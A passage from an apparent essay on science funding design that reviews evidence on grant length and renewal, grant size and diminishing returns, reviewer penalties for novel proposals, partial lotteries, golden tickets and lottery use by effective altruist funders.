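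The imaginary grants also left out renewal, which may matter more than the length of each term. FASEB reports that 86 percent of the first MIRA awards to come up for renewal were renewed, compared with 45.3 percent of R01 grants. If those rates applied at every review, a five-year MIRA would last 36 years on average, including renewals, and a four-year R01 about seven. Lengthening the R01 to seven years without changing its renewal rate would raise its average only to about 13 years. No renewal rate stays fixed for 36 years, but a funder could give scientists much more security by renewing more awards, without making each award longer. By Manso's reasoning, the funder should be lenient at the first renewal and stricter later, as HHMI was.

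Very long support has no clear advantage over five years in the existing comparisons. HHMI investigators typically keep their funding for about 16 years, yet Pioneer winners did nearly as well with five years. Since the groups differed in age, field and amount of funding, this only hints that most of the benefit comes early.

The freedom an award gives may well matter more than its length, but researchers have studied it less directly. In a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, 78 percent said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. Seven of the 21 Pioneer winners interviewed for an earlier evaluation had changed what they planned to study, which a grant tied to specific aims would have made harder. Neither result shows that the new directions were better.

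*The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) summarises a Japanese study that compared competitive project grants with block funding, which scientists receive without proposing a project. Work funded by competitive grants was more novel on average, but this was true only of high-status scientists. Among low-status scientists, block-funded work was more novel. Freedom from competition may therefore most help scientists who are not yet well known, whom HHMI and the Pioneer Award rarely choose.

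More money by itself might reduce exploration. In Myers and Tham's experiment, doubling the grant amount raised the share of professors who would expand their current projects by about two percentage points and lowered the share who would try new directions by about one point. The second result was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. One possible reason is that a small sum is enough to test a new idea, while using a large sum requires trained people and equipment that only an established project already has.

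The terms of an award also influence who wants it. When Myers and Tham asked professors to choose between grants, the average professor would give up only about $57,000, or 7 percent of a typical offer, to make the grant a year longer. Those most willing to accept less money for a longer grant tended to have cheaper research, have fewer other sources of funding and be less willing to take risks. A funder that offers longer but smaller awards to encourage bold work could therefore attract unusually cautious applicants.

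## Many small grants or a few large ones

A funder with a fixed budget can make larger grants only by making fewer of them. *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?* (Madsen, 2021) cites studies from several countries in which about 10 percent of researchers and institutions receive around 40 percent of the money. *How large of a grant size is appropriate?* (Duan, 2022) reports that the average grant in the largest programme of China's National Natural Science Foundation quadrupled between 2001 and 2020. Whether concentrating funding in fewer recipients slows science depends largely on how a researcher's output changes with grant size.

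### Diminishing returns and fixed costs

Suppose output grows with the square root of funding, so that four times the money yields twice the results. If a $1 million grant produces one unit of output, a $250,000 grant produces half a unit, so dividing the $1 million among four people produces two units. More generally, if output is proportional to Fᵇ, where F is the size of the grant, splitting a budget evenly among n equally able researchers multiplies total output by n¹⁻ᵇ. Splitting therefore increases output when b is below 1 and reduces it when b is above 1.

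Taken literally, the square-root rule means that a thousand grants of $1,000 would achieve about 32 times as much as one grant of $1 million. That is absurd, because real projects have costs to meet before they produce anything, such as equipment or the months it takes to learn a method. If each project has a fixed cost c, its output becomes √(F − c), and a budget of $1 million yields the following:

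| Fixed cost per project | Four grants of $250,000 | Two grants of $500,000 | One grant of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| $100,000 | 1.55 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| $200,000 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| $250,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| $400,000 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

One large grant produces more than four small ones when the fixed cost exceeds $200,000, and more than two when it exceeds about $333,000. The best grant size is c/(1 − b), which is twice the fixed cost in this example. A funder with slow, expensive reviews also has a reason to make larger grants, because assessing each proposal adds another fixed cost. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't show that grants are too large.

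### What studies of grant size have found

Of the 92 papers that Aagaard and colleagues examined, 19 compared grant size with scientific performance. In 17 of these, larger grants brought worse results, no clear improvement, or diminishing gains above some threshold. The other two found that larger grants did better, but did not check whether the gains tapered off.

The 17 results, out of 19, have different implications. If gains shrink only above a threshold, grants below it may still be too small, and the thresholds varied widely. At one NIH institute, output rose only modestly once a laboratory had $250,000 to $300,000 a year, and fell above about $750,000. At another, returns diminished only for grants worth more than about $4.5 million in total. The underlying evidence is also weak. Of the 24 papers in the review that related funding to performance in any way, 22 were observational and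 two were surveys, and ten reported simple correlations without adjusting for other factors.

*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) covers 12,720 researchers in Québec. It compares each researcher's average yearly grant income from 1998 to 2012 with the papers they published from 2000 to 2013. Estimates of b, the exponent relating output to funding, ranged from 0.08 to 0.32, depending on the field and the measure of output. At 0.25, doubling a researcher's funding would raise output by only 19 percent. For most measures, the gains slowed at around C$50,000 a year, and in natural science and engineering, output began to fall at about C$300,000.

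These estimates are fragile. When Mongeon and colleagues removed outliers, who made up less than 4 percent of the researchers in each field, most estimates rose sharply but stayed below 1. In natural science and engineering, b rose from 0.32 to 0.92 for all papers and from 0.24 to 1.22 for highly cited ones, and the 1.22 would favour large grants. The method may be partly responsible. It uses logarithms, but a fifth of the researchers had no grants, and zero has no logarithm. The analyst has to replace each zero with some small number, and the choice of number can change the result.

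The outliers included the 20 best-funded people in each field. In natural science and engineering, the top 20 received 40 times as much money as their colleagues and published five times as many papers, with slightly fewer citations per paper. In social science, the top 20 received 32 times as much money and published 19 times as many papers. Many of the best-funded scientists and engineers were deans or heads of department, who may be listed on applications for research that their colleagues do. Because the study divided each grant equally among its applicants, it may have credited a dean with money that paid for someone else's papers.

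In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) examined 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution, and found that grant size explained at most 28 percent of the differences in their output. They also compared one researcher who had a double-sized grant with two who had ordinary ones. The better-funded researcher's best paper would be expected to get 58 percent more citations than the best paper from any one ordinary grantee, but 14 percent fewer than the best paper from the pair. The pair also produced 20 percent more highly cited papers. Success varied so much between researchers that funding a second one did more than doubling the first one's grant, which is probably the most useful result for a funder that wants to explore.

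Their evidence on the number of papers is less clear. Among all the animal biologists, b was 0.40, but among those with more than about C$25,000 a year, it was 0.98. Among chemists with more than about C$16,000, it was 1.12. Above these thresholds, the number of papers rose roughly in proportion to funding.

A low b can also reflect papers that researchers would have written without the grant. Suppose a professor publishes three papers with no grant, and every $100,000 adds one more. The professor would then publish four papers with a $100,000 grant and seven with a $400,000 grant, which gives a b of 0.40. But the funder would gain nothing by splitting the larger grant, because each extra $100,000 adds one paper either way.

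### Who would receive the money instead

In May 2017 the NIH announced a plan to act on this kind of evidence by capping each scientist's funding at the equivalent of three standard project grants, but it dropped the plan a month later. Wahls (2018) argues for a stricter limit in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*. An internal NIH analysis had found that the citation impact of each additional dollar peaked at about $400,000 a year per investigator and was only 25 to 40 percent as high at $200,000 and $800,000. Wahls also cites figures in which a scientist's first project grant yields about five papers and a third yields about one. Wahls calculates that the NIH could support about 10,500 more investigators if it gave each one at least $200,000 and at most $800,000 a year.

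A fixed cost would produce the low return on small sums. But even if the curve is right, the best grant size is larger than $400,000. A funder dividing a budget into equal grants should choose the size with the highest average return per dollar. At $400,000, the next dollar achieves the most, which is normally more than the average dollar so far, so the average is still rising and will peak at a larger sum.

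Calling Bullshit's *The NIH's "Rule of 21"* (2017), a case study by the biologist Carl Bergstrom, raises the more basic objection that the curve compares different people. If review panels have any skill, scientists with three grants are more capable on average than those with one, who are more capable than applicants with none. Moving a third grant to an unfunded applicant would therefore yield fewer than five papers, and might lower the total.

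For example, suppose three scientists receive $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000 and publish one, five and twelve papers. A curve through these points is steepest between the first two scientists, so returns seem to diminish above $200,000. But if each scientist's output is proportional to their funding, moving $100,000 from the third scientist to the second would lose three papers and gain two and a half.

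Differences in ability also bias the comparison in favour of large grants. If more able researchers receive more money, some of the output credited to their large grants is due to their ability. Fortin and Currie avoided part of this problem by following the same researchers over time, and found that those whose grants grew did not, on average, publish more. Comparisons between researchers therefore probably overstate what large grants achieve for those who have them and what the same money would achieve for those who have none.

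Citation counts can also favor either large or small grants. Well-known scientists attract citations partly because they are well known, which makes large grants look better. Aagaard and colleagues think the benefits of small grants are larger than they appear, because citation measures may be biased against novel work. But citations can also understate the value of a large grant if its main product is a database or a group of trained students, because much of the credit for what follows will go to other people's papers.

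### Small grants and new topics

Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, tried to measure novelty more directly by counting "emerging keywords", the 5 percent of subject terms whose use was growing fastest at the time. For 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine, they counted these keywords in the papers that each grant's leader published over the next six years. Leaders with larger grants used more emerging keywords, but grants below 5 million yen, very roughly $45,000, were associated with the most keywords per yen. The same was true of the few keywords that became at least ten times as common within a decade.

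This method favours small grants because it counts everything the leader published, including work funded from other sources. Even a tiny grant would look very productive if it went to a scientist who already published a lot. The method also leaves out papers that other members of a large team wrote without the leader. And since the Japanese grants do not pay the leader's salary, 5 million yen funds more research than it would for someone without a university post. The study is therefore weak evidence about the best grant size, but it shows that many scientists without outstanding records took up new topics early.

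Canada's main funder of natural science and engineering has been moving towards larger grants. *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (Parhizkari and Ghiasi, 2026) found that the funder's total spending rose between 2001 and 2024 while the number of projects fell, especially after 2017. Funding mostly shifted towards medical and engineering subjects and away from chemistry, theoretical physics and space science. Fewer, larger grants may go together with less support for fundamental work, but the study did not test whether one caused the other or measure the research results. However, the decline in theoretical physics and chemistry was in awards for training students, while the grants that pay for basic research hardly changed.

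### The case for funding an elite

Hicks and Katz (2011) argue in *Equity and Excellence in Research Funding* that funders spread money too evenly. They say that a small number of scientists do much of the best work, but that officials are uncomfortable with very unequal distributions and never match funding to performance, which weakens the best scientists' incentives. Output is very unequal. Nintil's *Newton hypothesis* cites a study of 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011, in which the 1 percent who published every year accounted for 87 percent of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. But steady funding helps people publish every year, so unequal output is partly a result of unequal funding.

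Unequal talent can justify unequal grants even when returns diminish. Suppose four researchers share $1 million, output grows with the square root of funding, and one of them produces three times as much as the others from the same amount. Equal grants yield 3 units, and so does giving everything to the best researcher. The best division gives that person $750,000 and the others about $83,000 each, for a total of 3.5 units. But if the funder gives the large grant to one of the others, the total is 2.3 units. To do better than equal grants, the funder must identify the best researcher more than about 60 percent of the time. Expert panels may manage that when candidates have long records, as candidates for Howard Hughes appointments did, but someone with an untried approach may have little record to judge.

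Having several funders might help an elite emerge. In *Research Performance and Resource Allocation*, Hicks and Katz (2009) suggest that many small decisions, each made by people who dislike inequality, could add up to a more unequal distribution than any of them would choose. Madsen and Aagaard describe a similar process in Denmark, but see it as a problem.

Some research is impossible with small grants. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) gives large telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers as examples. It also reports the argument that small groups often lack the critical mass of people needed for major advances. But that critical mass seems fairly low. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær, 2016) puts it at about five to eight people, based on earlier studies. *Research groups* (Cook, Grange and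 Eyre-Walker, 2015) reports that in most studies, papers per member either fell as groups grew or were unrelated to group size.

Bloch and colleagues also studied 57 Danish centres of excellence, most of which had funding for ten years. Centres with larger grants performed better, but only up to a certain grant size. Over time, performance seemed to decline in the largest centres and improve in the smaller half. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell from it whether the same scientists would have done as well with ordinary grants.

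### Large teams and disruptive work

Large grants often pay for large teams, which may do a different kind of research. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed tens of millions of papers, patents and software projects. They found that large teams tended to build on recent, popular ideas, while small teams more often produced work that changed a field's direction. Their measure, the disruption index, is

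D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

where nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both, and nₖ is the number that cite only its references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, the index is 0.4. A paper scores 1 if later authors cite it and ignore everything it drew on, as though it had replaced the earlier work. It scores −1 if every later paper that cites either it or its sources cites both.

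Critics argue that the index depends on the length of a paper's reference list. A long list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which can make the paper look less disruptive regardless of its content. Using an alternative measure called oneD, these critics found that large teams are more disruptive than small ones. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that oneD counts work that develops existing ideas as disruptive and is also sensitive to list length. They report that large teams are still more likely to produce strongly developmental work after adjusting for list length. Wu also worked on the original study, so confirmation from other researchers would be more persuasive.

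Even if the original finding is correct, splitting a large team into several small ones may not make its members more original. People who want to overturn a field's ideas may prefer to work in small groups, and some projects that develop existing ideas need many people.

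## How reviewers treat novel proposals, and what lotteries change

Most science funders rely heavily on expert reviewers to decide who gets a grant. If reviewers mark down unfamiliar ideas, a field can explore too little even when its funders want to take risks.

### How reviewers score novel ideas

We usually don't find out how good a rejected proposal was, so it is hard to tell whether reviewers undervalue novel ideas or novel ideas are worse on average. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, came closer than most to separating these explanations. They worked with an American medical school on a competition for research ideas about hormone-related disease, which drew 150 proposals of about six pages each. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each one 15 proposals, producing 2,130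 scores. Evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or what anyone else thought.

To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian label each proposal with the standard keywords for indexing medical papers. They then calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature, and ranked the proposals from least to most novel.

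The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones, with a 95 percent range of roughly 1.4 to 3.9. That gap is large, slightly more than the standard deviation of all scores (2.6). The estimate uses 689 scores for proposals from inside the university, where Boudreau and colleagues could adjust for the topic, the proposal's length and the author's publications and citations. It assumes that scores change at a constant rate as novelty rises, but at low levels of novelty a small increase raised scores, and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

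Evaluators were also harder on proposals close to their own field. The closest experts gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones, perhaps because they saw more of the flaws. If only the closest experts had judged the proposals, the average proposal would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking. Proposals went to evaluators at random, so greater expertise very probably caused the lower scores.

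The result for novelty is less secure, because nobody can assign novelty at random. Boudreau and colleagues accept that very novel proposals may have a lower expected value, and they did not follow the projects to find out. Their experiment is good evidence that reviewers score very novel proposals lower, but not that they are wrong to do so.

### Novel records at the European Research Council

A funder could respond by telling its reviewers to accept more risk. The European Research Council did this from the start, reminding panel members that its mission was "high risk/high gain" and leaving the selection to them. Veugelers and colleagues, who found little increase in novel work after scientists won these grants, also looked at whom the panels selected. They scored a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, with higher scores for journals from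 distant fields. They classed an applicant's record as highly novel if it included a paper from the previous five years that scored in the top 1 percent of its field. About 14 percent of applicants had such a paper.

Before any adjustment, these applicants won about as often as everyone else. But they were also more likely to have a paper in the top 1 percent by citations, which roughly doubled an applicant's chance of winning. After adjusting for citations, number of papers, field, country and other characteristics, Veugelers and colleagues found a clear penalty for novelty. The table converts their estimates into chances of winning for an applicant who would have a 10 percent chance with neither kind of paper.

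| Record over the previous five years | All applicants | Early-career | Established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of paper | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Highly novel paper only | 7% | 6% | 8% |
| Both kinds | 15% | 16% | 15% |
| Highly cited paper only | 20% | 21% | 20% |

Among established scientists without a highly cited paper, the drop from 10 to 8 percent could be due to chance. The penalty for young scientists is more worrying for exploration, because they have the fewest alternatives if a panel rejects them. In the journal version of the study, Veugelers and colleagues add that the penalty was larger for applicants outside the leading institutions.

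The penalty shrank when Veugelers and colleagues widened "highly novel" to the top 5 percent, which fits Boudreau and colleagues' finding that reviewers object mainly to extreme novelty. In an interview, one panel member warned applicants not to be fooled by the slogan and to remember "the feasibility aspects". Veugelers and colleagues could not read the proposals or the reviewers' comments. Some applicants with novel records may have proposed ordinary projects, and panels may have rejected them for reasons unrelated to novelty.

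*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) examined every application to a leading Swiss programme and found a similar pattern. Novel scientists received lower ratings and fewer grants than others, but they were more likely to apply, so a shortage of novel applicants was not the problem there. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a systematic review of 105 studies that found bias against innovative work to be the clearest documented effect of grant review.

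### How well scores predict results

A penalty for novelty might be worth accepting if reviewers were very good at choosing among the remaining proposals. The largest body of evidence on this covers 137,215 project grants that the NIH awarded from 1980 to 2008. NIH panels give each application a percentile score, where lower is better. Among grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, and whose leaders had similar backgrounds, a score ten points worse was associated with about 7 percent fewer papers, 15 percent fewer citations, and 22 percent fewer papers in the top 0.1 percent by citations. The panels therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' records.

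Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much less favourable conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, the score explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. Choosing the better-scored of two grants, one from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, would identify the more cited one 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 percent produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top fifth of applications and let chance or the agency's priorities decide among them.

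The two analyses disagree about whether panels can usefully rank good proposals, but their numbers conflict less than their conclusions do. Fang and colleagues estimate that each percentile point of improvement in score was associated with 9.6 more citations on average. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 20, funding the better half would improve the average score from 10 to 5 and yield about 48 more citations per grant than a lottery would. The average grant in the full dataset had 291 citations, so this is a gain of roughly a sixth. Citations vary so much that scores are very weak predictors for any single grant, but small differences add up over thousands of grants.

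The true gain is probably smaller. Older grants tended to have worse scores, and papers received fewer citations in those years, so part of the 9.6 may not reflect the panels' judgement. The larger analysis compared grants from the same year, which avoided this problem, but it included many grants with scores that would not win funding today. The most useful test would apply the larger analysis's adjustments to the top fifth alone.

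Neither analysis shows whether panels miss untried ideas. Both cover only applications that won funding, so they cannot show what the rejected ones would have achieved. Both also rely on citations, and highly novel papers take longer to become highly cited. A panel could be good at predicting citations and still reject the approaches a field most needs to explore.

Chance already affects which proposals win funding. Wang cites an Australian study that simulated how 2,705 applications would have fared with different sets of reviewers. Of the 620 applications that had won funding, 59 percent would have been rejected in some of the simulations. Only 9 percent of all the applications would have been funded in every simulation.

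### How a partial lottery works

In a partial lottery, reviewers screen proposals for quality and chance chooses among those that pass. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its Small Research Grants this way since 2022. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the process has two stages:

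1. Fellows of the academy check whether each application meets a quality threshold.
2. A random draw allocates the grants among all the applications that do.

The fellows do not have to decide whether one good application is slightly better than another, which was part of the appeal for an oversubscribed scheme.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance more narrowly, to settle near-ties. Heyard and colleagues, whose analysis Wang describes, modelled the uncertainty in the foundation's review scores and found that rankings near the funding line were not reliable enough to justify a sharp cut-off. They proposed drawing lots within a band around the line. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and money for 30. If 22 are clearly above the line and 60 clearly below it, the other 18 enter a draw for the remaining eight grants, and each has a 44 percent chance.

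How much either design helps an untried idea depends on the screening. In Avin's simulation, the lottery did well because it funded projects that reviewers could not judge, but in a real partial lottery those projects have to get past the reviewers first. Suppose that novel proposals are rare and as good as any others, but reviewers score them one standard deviation too low. The funder can afford a tenth of all proposals, and its screen passes 60 percent of the conventional ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the chances of funding are:

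| Method | Conventional proposal | Equally good novel proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the highest scores | 10% | 1% |
| Screen, then draw | 10% | 4% |
| Draw from everyone | 10% | 10% |

The partial lottery more than triples the novel proposal's chance of funding but does not make it equal. A draw limited to near-ties would help less, because few novel proposals would score well enough to qualify. A funder that wants to use chance to explore should therefore pay more attention to how low it sets the qualifying score than to the draw itself.

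Economic theory gives a different reason for drawing lots, which is to save on reviewing. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) models a funder that has one grant and can check any applicant's claims at a cost. In the model, the best procedure is to announce a threshold and ask applicants how good their projects are. If anyone claims to be above the threshold, the funder checks the strongest claim. If nobody does, it draws lots. The threshold rises as checking becomes more expensive or the applicants become more alike, so the funder uses the lottery more often.

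Carnehl and colleagues also describe two drawbacks of lotteries. When selection depends less on merit, people with weaker projects have more reason to apply. And in a model where applicants can improve their proposals by working harder, the funder benefits from a firm, demanding threshold but not from random allocation.

### What the lottery trials found

The British Academy's applicant pool grew by about 70 percent after it introduced a lottery. The most recent round drew more than 1,100 applications, compared with around 600 before the lottery. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …*, compared the lottery scheme with two of the academy's fellowships, before and after the switch. They estimate that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year, so a general rise in demand probably doesn't explain the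 growth.

In each round, about 60 percent of applicants passed the quality threshold. The theory predicts that a lottery will attract weaker applications, but the steady pass rate gives no sign that the pool got worse as it grew. However, the academy has not given a comparable pass rate from before the lottery, and its fellows may have adjusted their standards. If the number of grants stayed the same, a 70 percent increase in applications would also cut each applicant's chance of a grant by about two-fifths, and more people would spend time on applications that fail.

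The share of applications from researchers of Asian or British Asian heritage rose from 13 to 19 percent, and their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 percent. For Black and Black British researchers, the share of applications rose from 3 to 4 percent and the share of awards from 2 to 3 percent. For both groups, the gap between the two shares stayed about the same, so the lottery seems to have changed who won mainly by changing who applied. The share of awards going to people outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, including independent researchers, rose only from 85 to 87 percent. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a broader pool of applicants could bring a broader range of ideas, but they analysed applicants' characteristics, not their projects.

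A lottery also allows a fair comparison between funded and unfunded applicants, because only chance separates them. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by screened lottery since 2013. A study of the grants followed 88 winners and losers for an average of 3.8 years, according to HERC, the Oxford health economics centre whose researchers worked on it. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. The 95 percent range for papers was 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants could have cut output by a third or raised it by almost two-fifths.

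The study avoids the main weakness of the research on Howard Hughes investigators, which could not rule out that the funder had picked people who would have done better anyway. But the study was too small to give a precise estimate. Precision improves roughly with the square root of the number of people, so reducing the margin of error to about 10 percent either way would take around 1,300 researchers. If 60 percent of 1,100 applicants enter the British Academy's draw each year, two rounds could provide that many. Some of the researchers who ran the study are working with the academy on its data, though a result for small grants in the humanities and social sciences might not carry over to other fields.

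The New Zealand and British designs still require every applicant to write a proposal, and writing proposals accounts for most of the cost. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* cites estimates that peer review, including applicants' time, costs between 10 and 35 percent of the money awarded. A German funder, the Stiftung Hochschullehre, therefore held its lottery before asking for full proposals. Applicants to its *Freiraum* programme, which pays for projects to improve university teaching, first outlined their idea in no more than 1,500 characters, according to the Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025). After an eligibility check, the funder drew 500 of them at random to write full proposals, which reviewers then judged in the usual way.

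*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, by Luebber, Krach and colleagues, compared the programme before and after the change. Applications from women rose by 10 percent, funded projects led by women rose by 23 percent, and the estimated cost of the whole process fell by 68 percent. The saving is easy to believe, since most applicants wrote a paragraph or two instead of a full proposal. The effect on women is less certain, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that other changes caused the increases.

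Drawing lots before review has a drawback for exploration, as Krach acknowledged to the Times Higher Education. If 5,000 people apply and 500 get through the draw, the best idea has a 10 percent chance of reaching a reviewer. If ten people have equally good ideas, the chance that at least one gets through is 65 percent. Drawing first is therefore riskier in a field where a promising approach may have a single advocate. Luebber replied that there is hardly any evidence that other systems are better at finding such ideas.

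Applicants may also dislike the principle of a lottery. *Sceptics and champions*, by Davies and Ingram, describes a trial at the University of Leeds, which used a partial lottery in 2023 to fund projects to improve its research culture. Fourteen reviewers worked in pairs and answered yes or no to six questions about each proposal, such as whether its aims were clear and achievable. Of 26 new applications, 14 failed, while six passed on all six questions and won funding. The other six passed on five questions and were ranked at random, and there was enough money left to fund one of them.

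Twelve of the 31 applicants answered a questionnaire. Seven said the lottery had not affected their decision to apply, and three said it had discouraged them. One complained that a weaker proposal could win while theirs lost. Some reviewers found yes-or-no judgements too crude, but every reviewer finished their work, whereas 15 reviews had been left incomplete the previous year. These numbers are small, and chance decided only one of the 12 grants the university made, so the trial is better evidence of how people react to the idea of a lottery than of its effects. Wang cites a larger study in which applicants for New Zealand's Explorer Grants favoured random allocation by about two to one.

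The British Academy and German trials measured fairness by looking at who applied and who won, and the German trial also estimated costs. The New Zealand trial measured papers and citations. None of the three measured whether the winning projects were more novel or led to more discoveries. The British Academy has extended its trial to 2028, partly because the first three years were too short to assess the results of research funded by grants that last up to two years.

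The Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" programme was more closely connected to exploration, since it set out to fund risky research and used a lottery alongside peer review. *Everyone Is Equal in the Lottery Drum* (2025) presents findings from the research that accompanied it. But the programme asked for risky ideas, so the lottery would explain only part of the boldness of its grants.

### Golden tickets

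A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the panel would not. The idea is that averaging reviewers' scores favours proposals nobody objects to, while an original proposal may have a single strong supporter who has seen something the others missed. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme one golden ticket per round since 2017. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials for the 2027 fiscal year.

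Reviewers would have many proposals on which to use their tickets. In one set of 239 unfunded Swiss proposals that Wang examined, 53 had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. It is harder to establish whether those reviewers were right. According to Wang, the published study of the Villum Experiment uses interviews and surveys to examine how grantees perceive risk. It does not compare the projects that reviewers rescued with others the foundation could have funded for the same money.

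Wang made such a comparison with papers instead of grants. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, publishes reviewers' scores for both rejected and accepted submissions. Wang took 10,625 submissions rejected between 2017 and 2024 and asked which ones a funder should have rescued, judging by their citations over the next two years. For each year, Wang ranked the rejected papers by several rules and selected a number equal to 10 percent of that year's accepted papers. Wang also checked the results using smaller selections.

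Suppose one rejected paper has scores of 8, 4, 4 and 4, and another has 6, 6, 5 and 5. A rule that imitates golden tickets would choose the first because one reviewer scored it highly, even though the second has the higher average and would be the panel's next choice.

The table compares each rule with choosing rejected papers at random. The gains are in citation percentiles, so a gain of 5 would move the average paper from, say, the 40th percentile of its year to the 45th.

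| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Gain over a lottery | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Lone enthusiast | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The runners-up beat the papers with only one enthusiastic reviewer by almost eight percentile points. A single very high score was a good sign by itself, but it added nothing once Wang accounted for the average score. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers from the same year with the same average score and number of reviewers. Only one paper in each pair had any reviewer who scored it above the acceptance line, yet the two groups had almost identical citations.

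The test is somewhat unfair to golden tickets. Wang measured lone enthusiasm by the gap between the two highest scores, after removing the gap's association with the average score. The rule therefore ignores the average, so it is not very surprising that it lost to a rule that uses the average. A reviewer with a real ticket would probably save it for a proposal that at least some colleagues thought respectable, and might know things that a score does not capture. Reviewers with only one ticket would also think carefully about where to use it. Wang could not reproduce that scarcity because the conference's records do not identify reviewers from one paper to the next.

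The measure of success matters even more, because supporters of golden tickets hope for a rare breakthrough, while Wang compared average citations. A rule that finds one revolutionary paper and many failures could easily have a lower average. Wang could also find citation records for only about 70 percent of the rejected papers. Wang filled in the missing records under three different assumptions, and the overall pattern did not change. But if the lone enthusiasts were right mainly about the untraceable papers, the study would not show it.

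Still, Wang's result puts the burden of proof on supporters of golden tickets. A funder that wants to make a few more grants can go further down its existing list, which needs no new procedure. The NIH's heart, lung and blood institute did this with extra money from the 2009 economic stimulus, funding 165 grants that had missed the usual cut-off. Their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 grants that had made it. This suggests that the institute could have funded more good work, though nobody has shown that the extra projects were unusually original.

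Wang's findings also qualify the case for lotteries. Accepting the highest-scoring rejected papers clearly worked better than drawing at random from all rejected papers, so the scores contained useful information below the acceptance line. But funders usually hold a draw among proposals that have already passed a quality check, where differences are smaller and scores are probably less informative.

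People who are given discretion over funding do not always use it boldly. Programme directors at ARPA-E, an American agency for energy research, choose projects themselves, and they tended to pick proposals that divided reviewers, without significantly worse short-term results. But when the National Science Foundation let programme officers fund high-risk ideas without outside review, Veugelers and colleagues note that the officers routinely spent only a small part of the money available, even though several of the projects they funded had transformative results. Reviewers may also hesitate to use a golden ticket, because whoever uses one has to answer for the project if it fails.

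### Whether effective altruist funders should draw lots

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, has influenced several of the funders that support alignment research. A literature review on random choice, written for people in the movement, examined whether funders such as Open Philanthropy would make better grants if they left some of the decision to chance. The review took about 90 hours and was inconclusive.

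Many arguments for lotteries are based on real flaws in choosing the highest-rated option, but a lottery would not correct those flaws. For example, the project with the highest score is usually worse than it looks, because a top score tends to include some luck, but it may still be the best choice. Similarly, the top-rated of ten projects might have only a 30 percent chance of being the best, but a project picked at random would have a 10 percent chance.

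Even very weak judgement is better than none by this standard. Suppose a grantmaker's scores have a correlation of only 0.09 with results, about as weak as that of NIH scores among the top fifth of grants. If scores follow a bell curve, the top-rated of ten projects would do about 0.14 standard deviations better on average than one chosen at random. A lottery can do better only if the scores are biased, as they may be against novel ideas, or if producing them costs more than the improvement is worth.

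Other arguments in the literature are about fairness, which the review set aside to focus on how much good a grant could be expected to do. The simulations that favor lotteries, including Avin's, show that random choice can be better than some kinds of deliberate choice, but not how often or by how much. They also offer no practical way to work this out for a particular funder. The case for lotteries seemed strongest in situations that closely resemble institutional science funding, but even there the review could not establish whether a lottery would be the best method.

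The review also mostly left out the resources used in selection and the effect of a lottery on who applies. The British and German trials have since measured both, and a grantmaker with too few evaluators might care about them more than about a small difference in the expected quality of its grants.

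## How large fields settle on established ideas

Researchers may ignore untried approaches even when a funder pays for them, because they decide for themselves what to read, cite and build on. Those decisions may favour established ideas more strongly as a field grows. If so, the problem could become serious in AI safety, where researchers produced about eleven times as many preprints in 2025 as in 2021.

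### What happens to citations as a field grows

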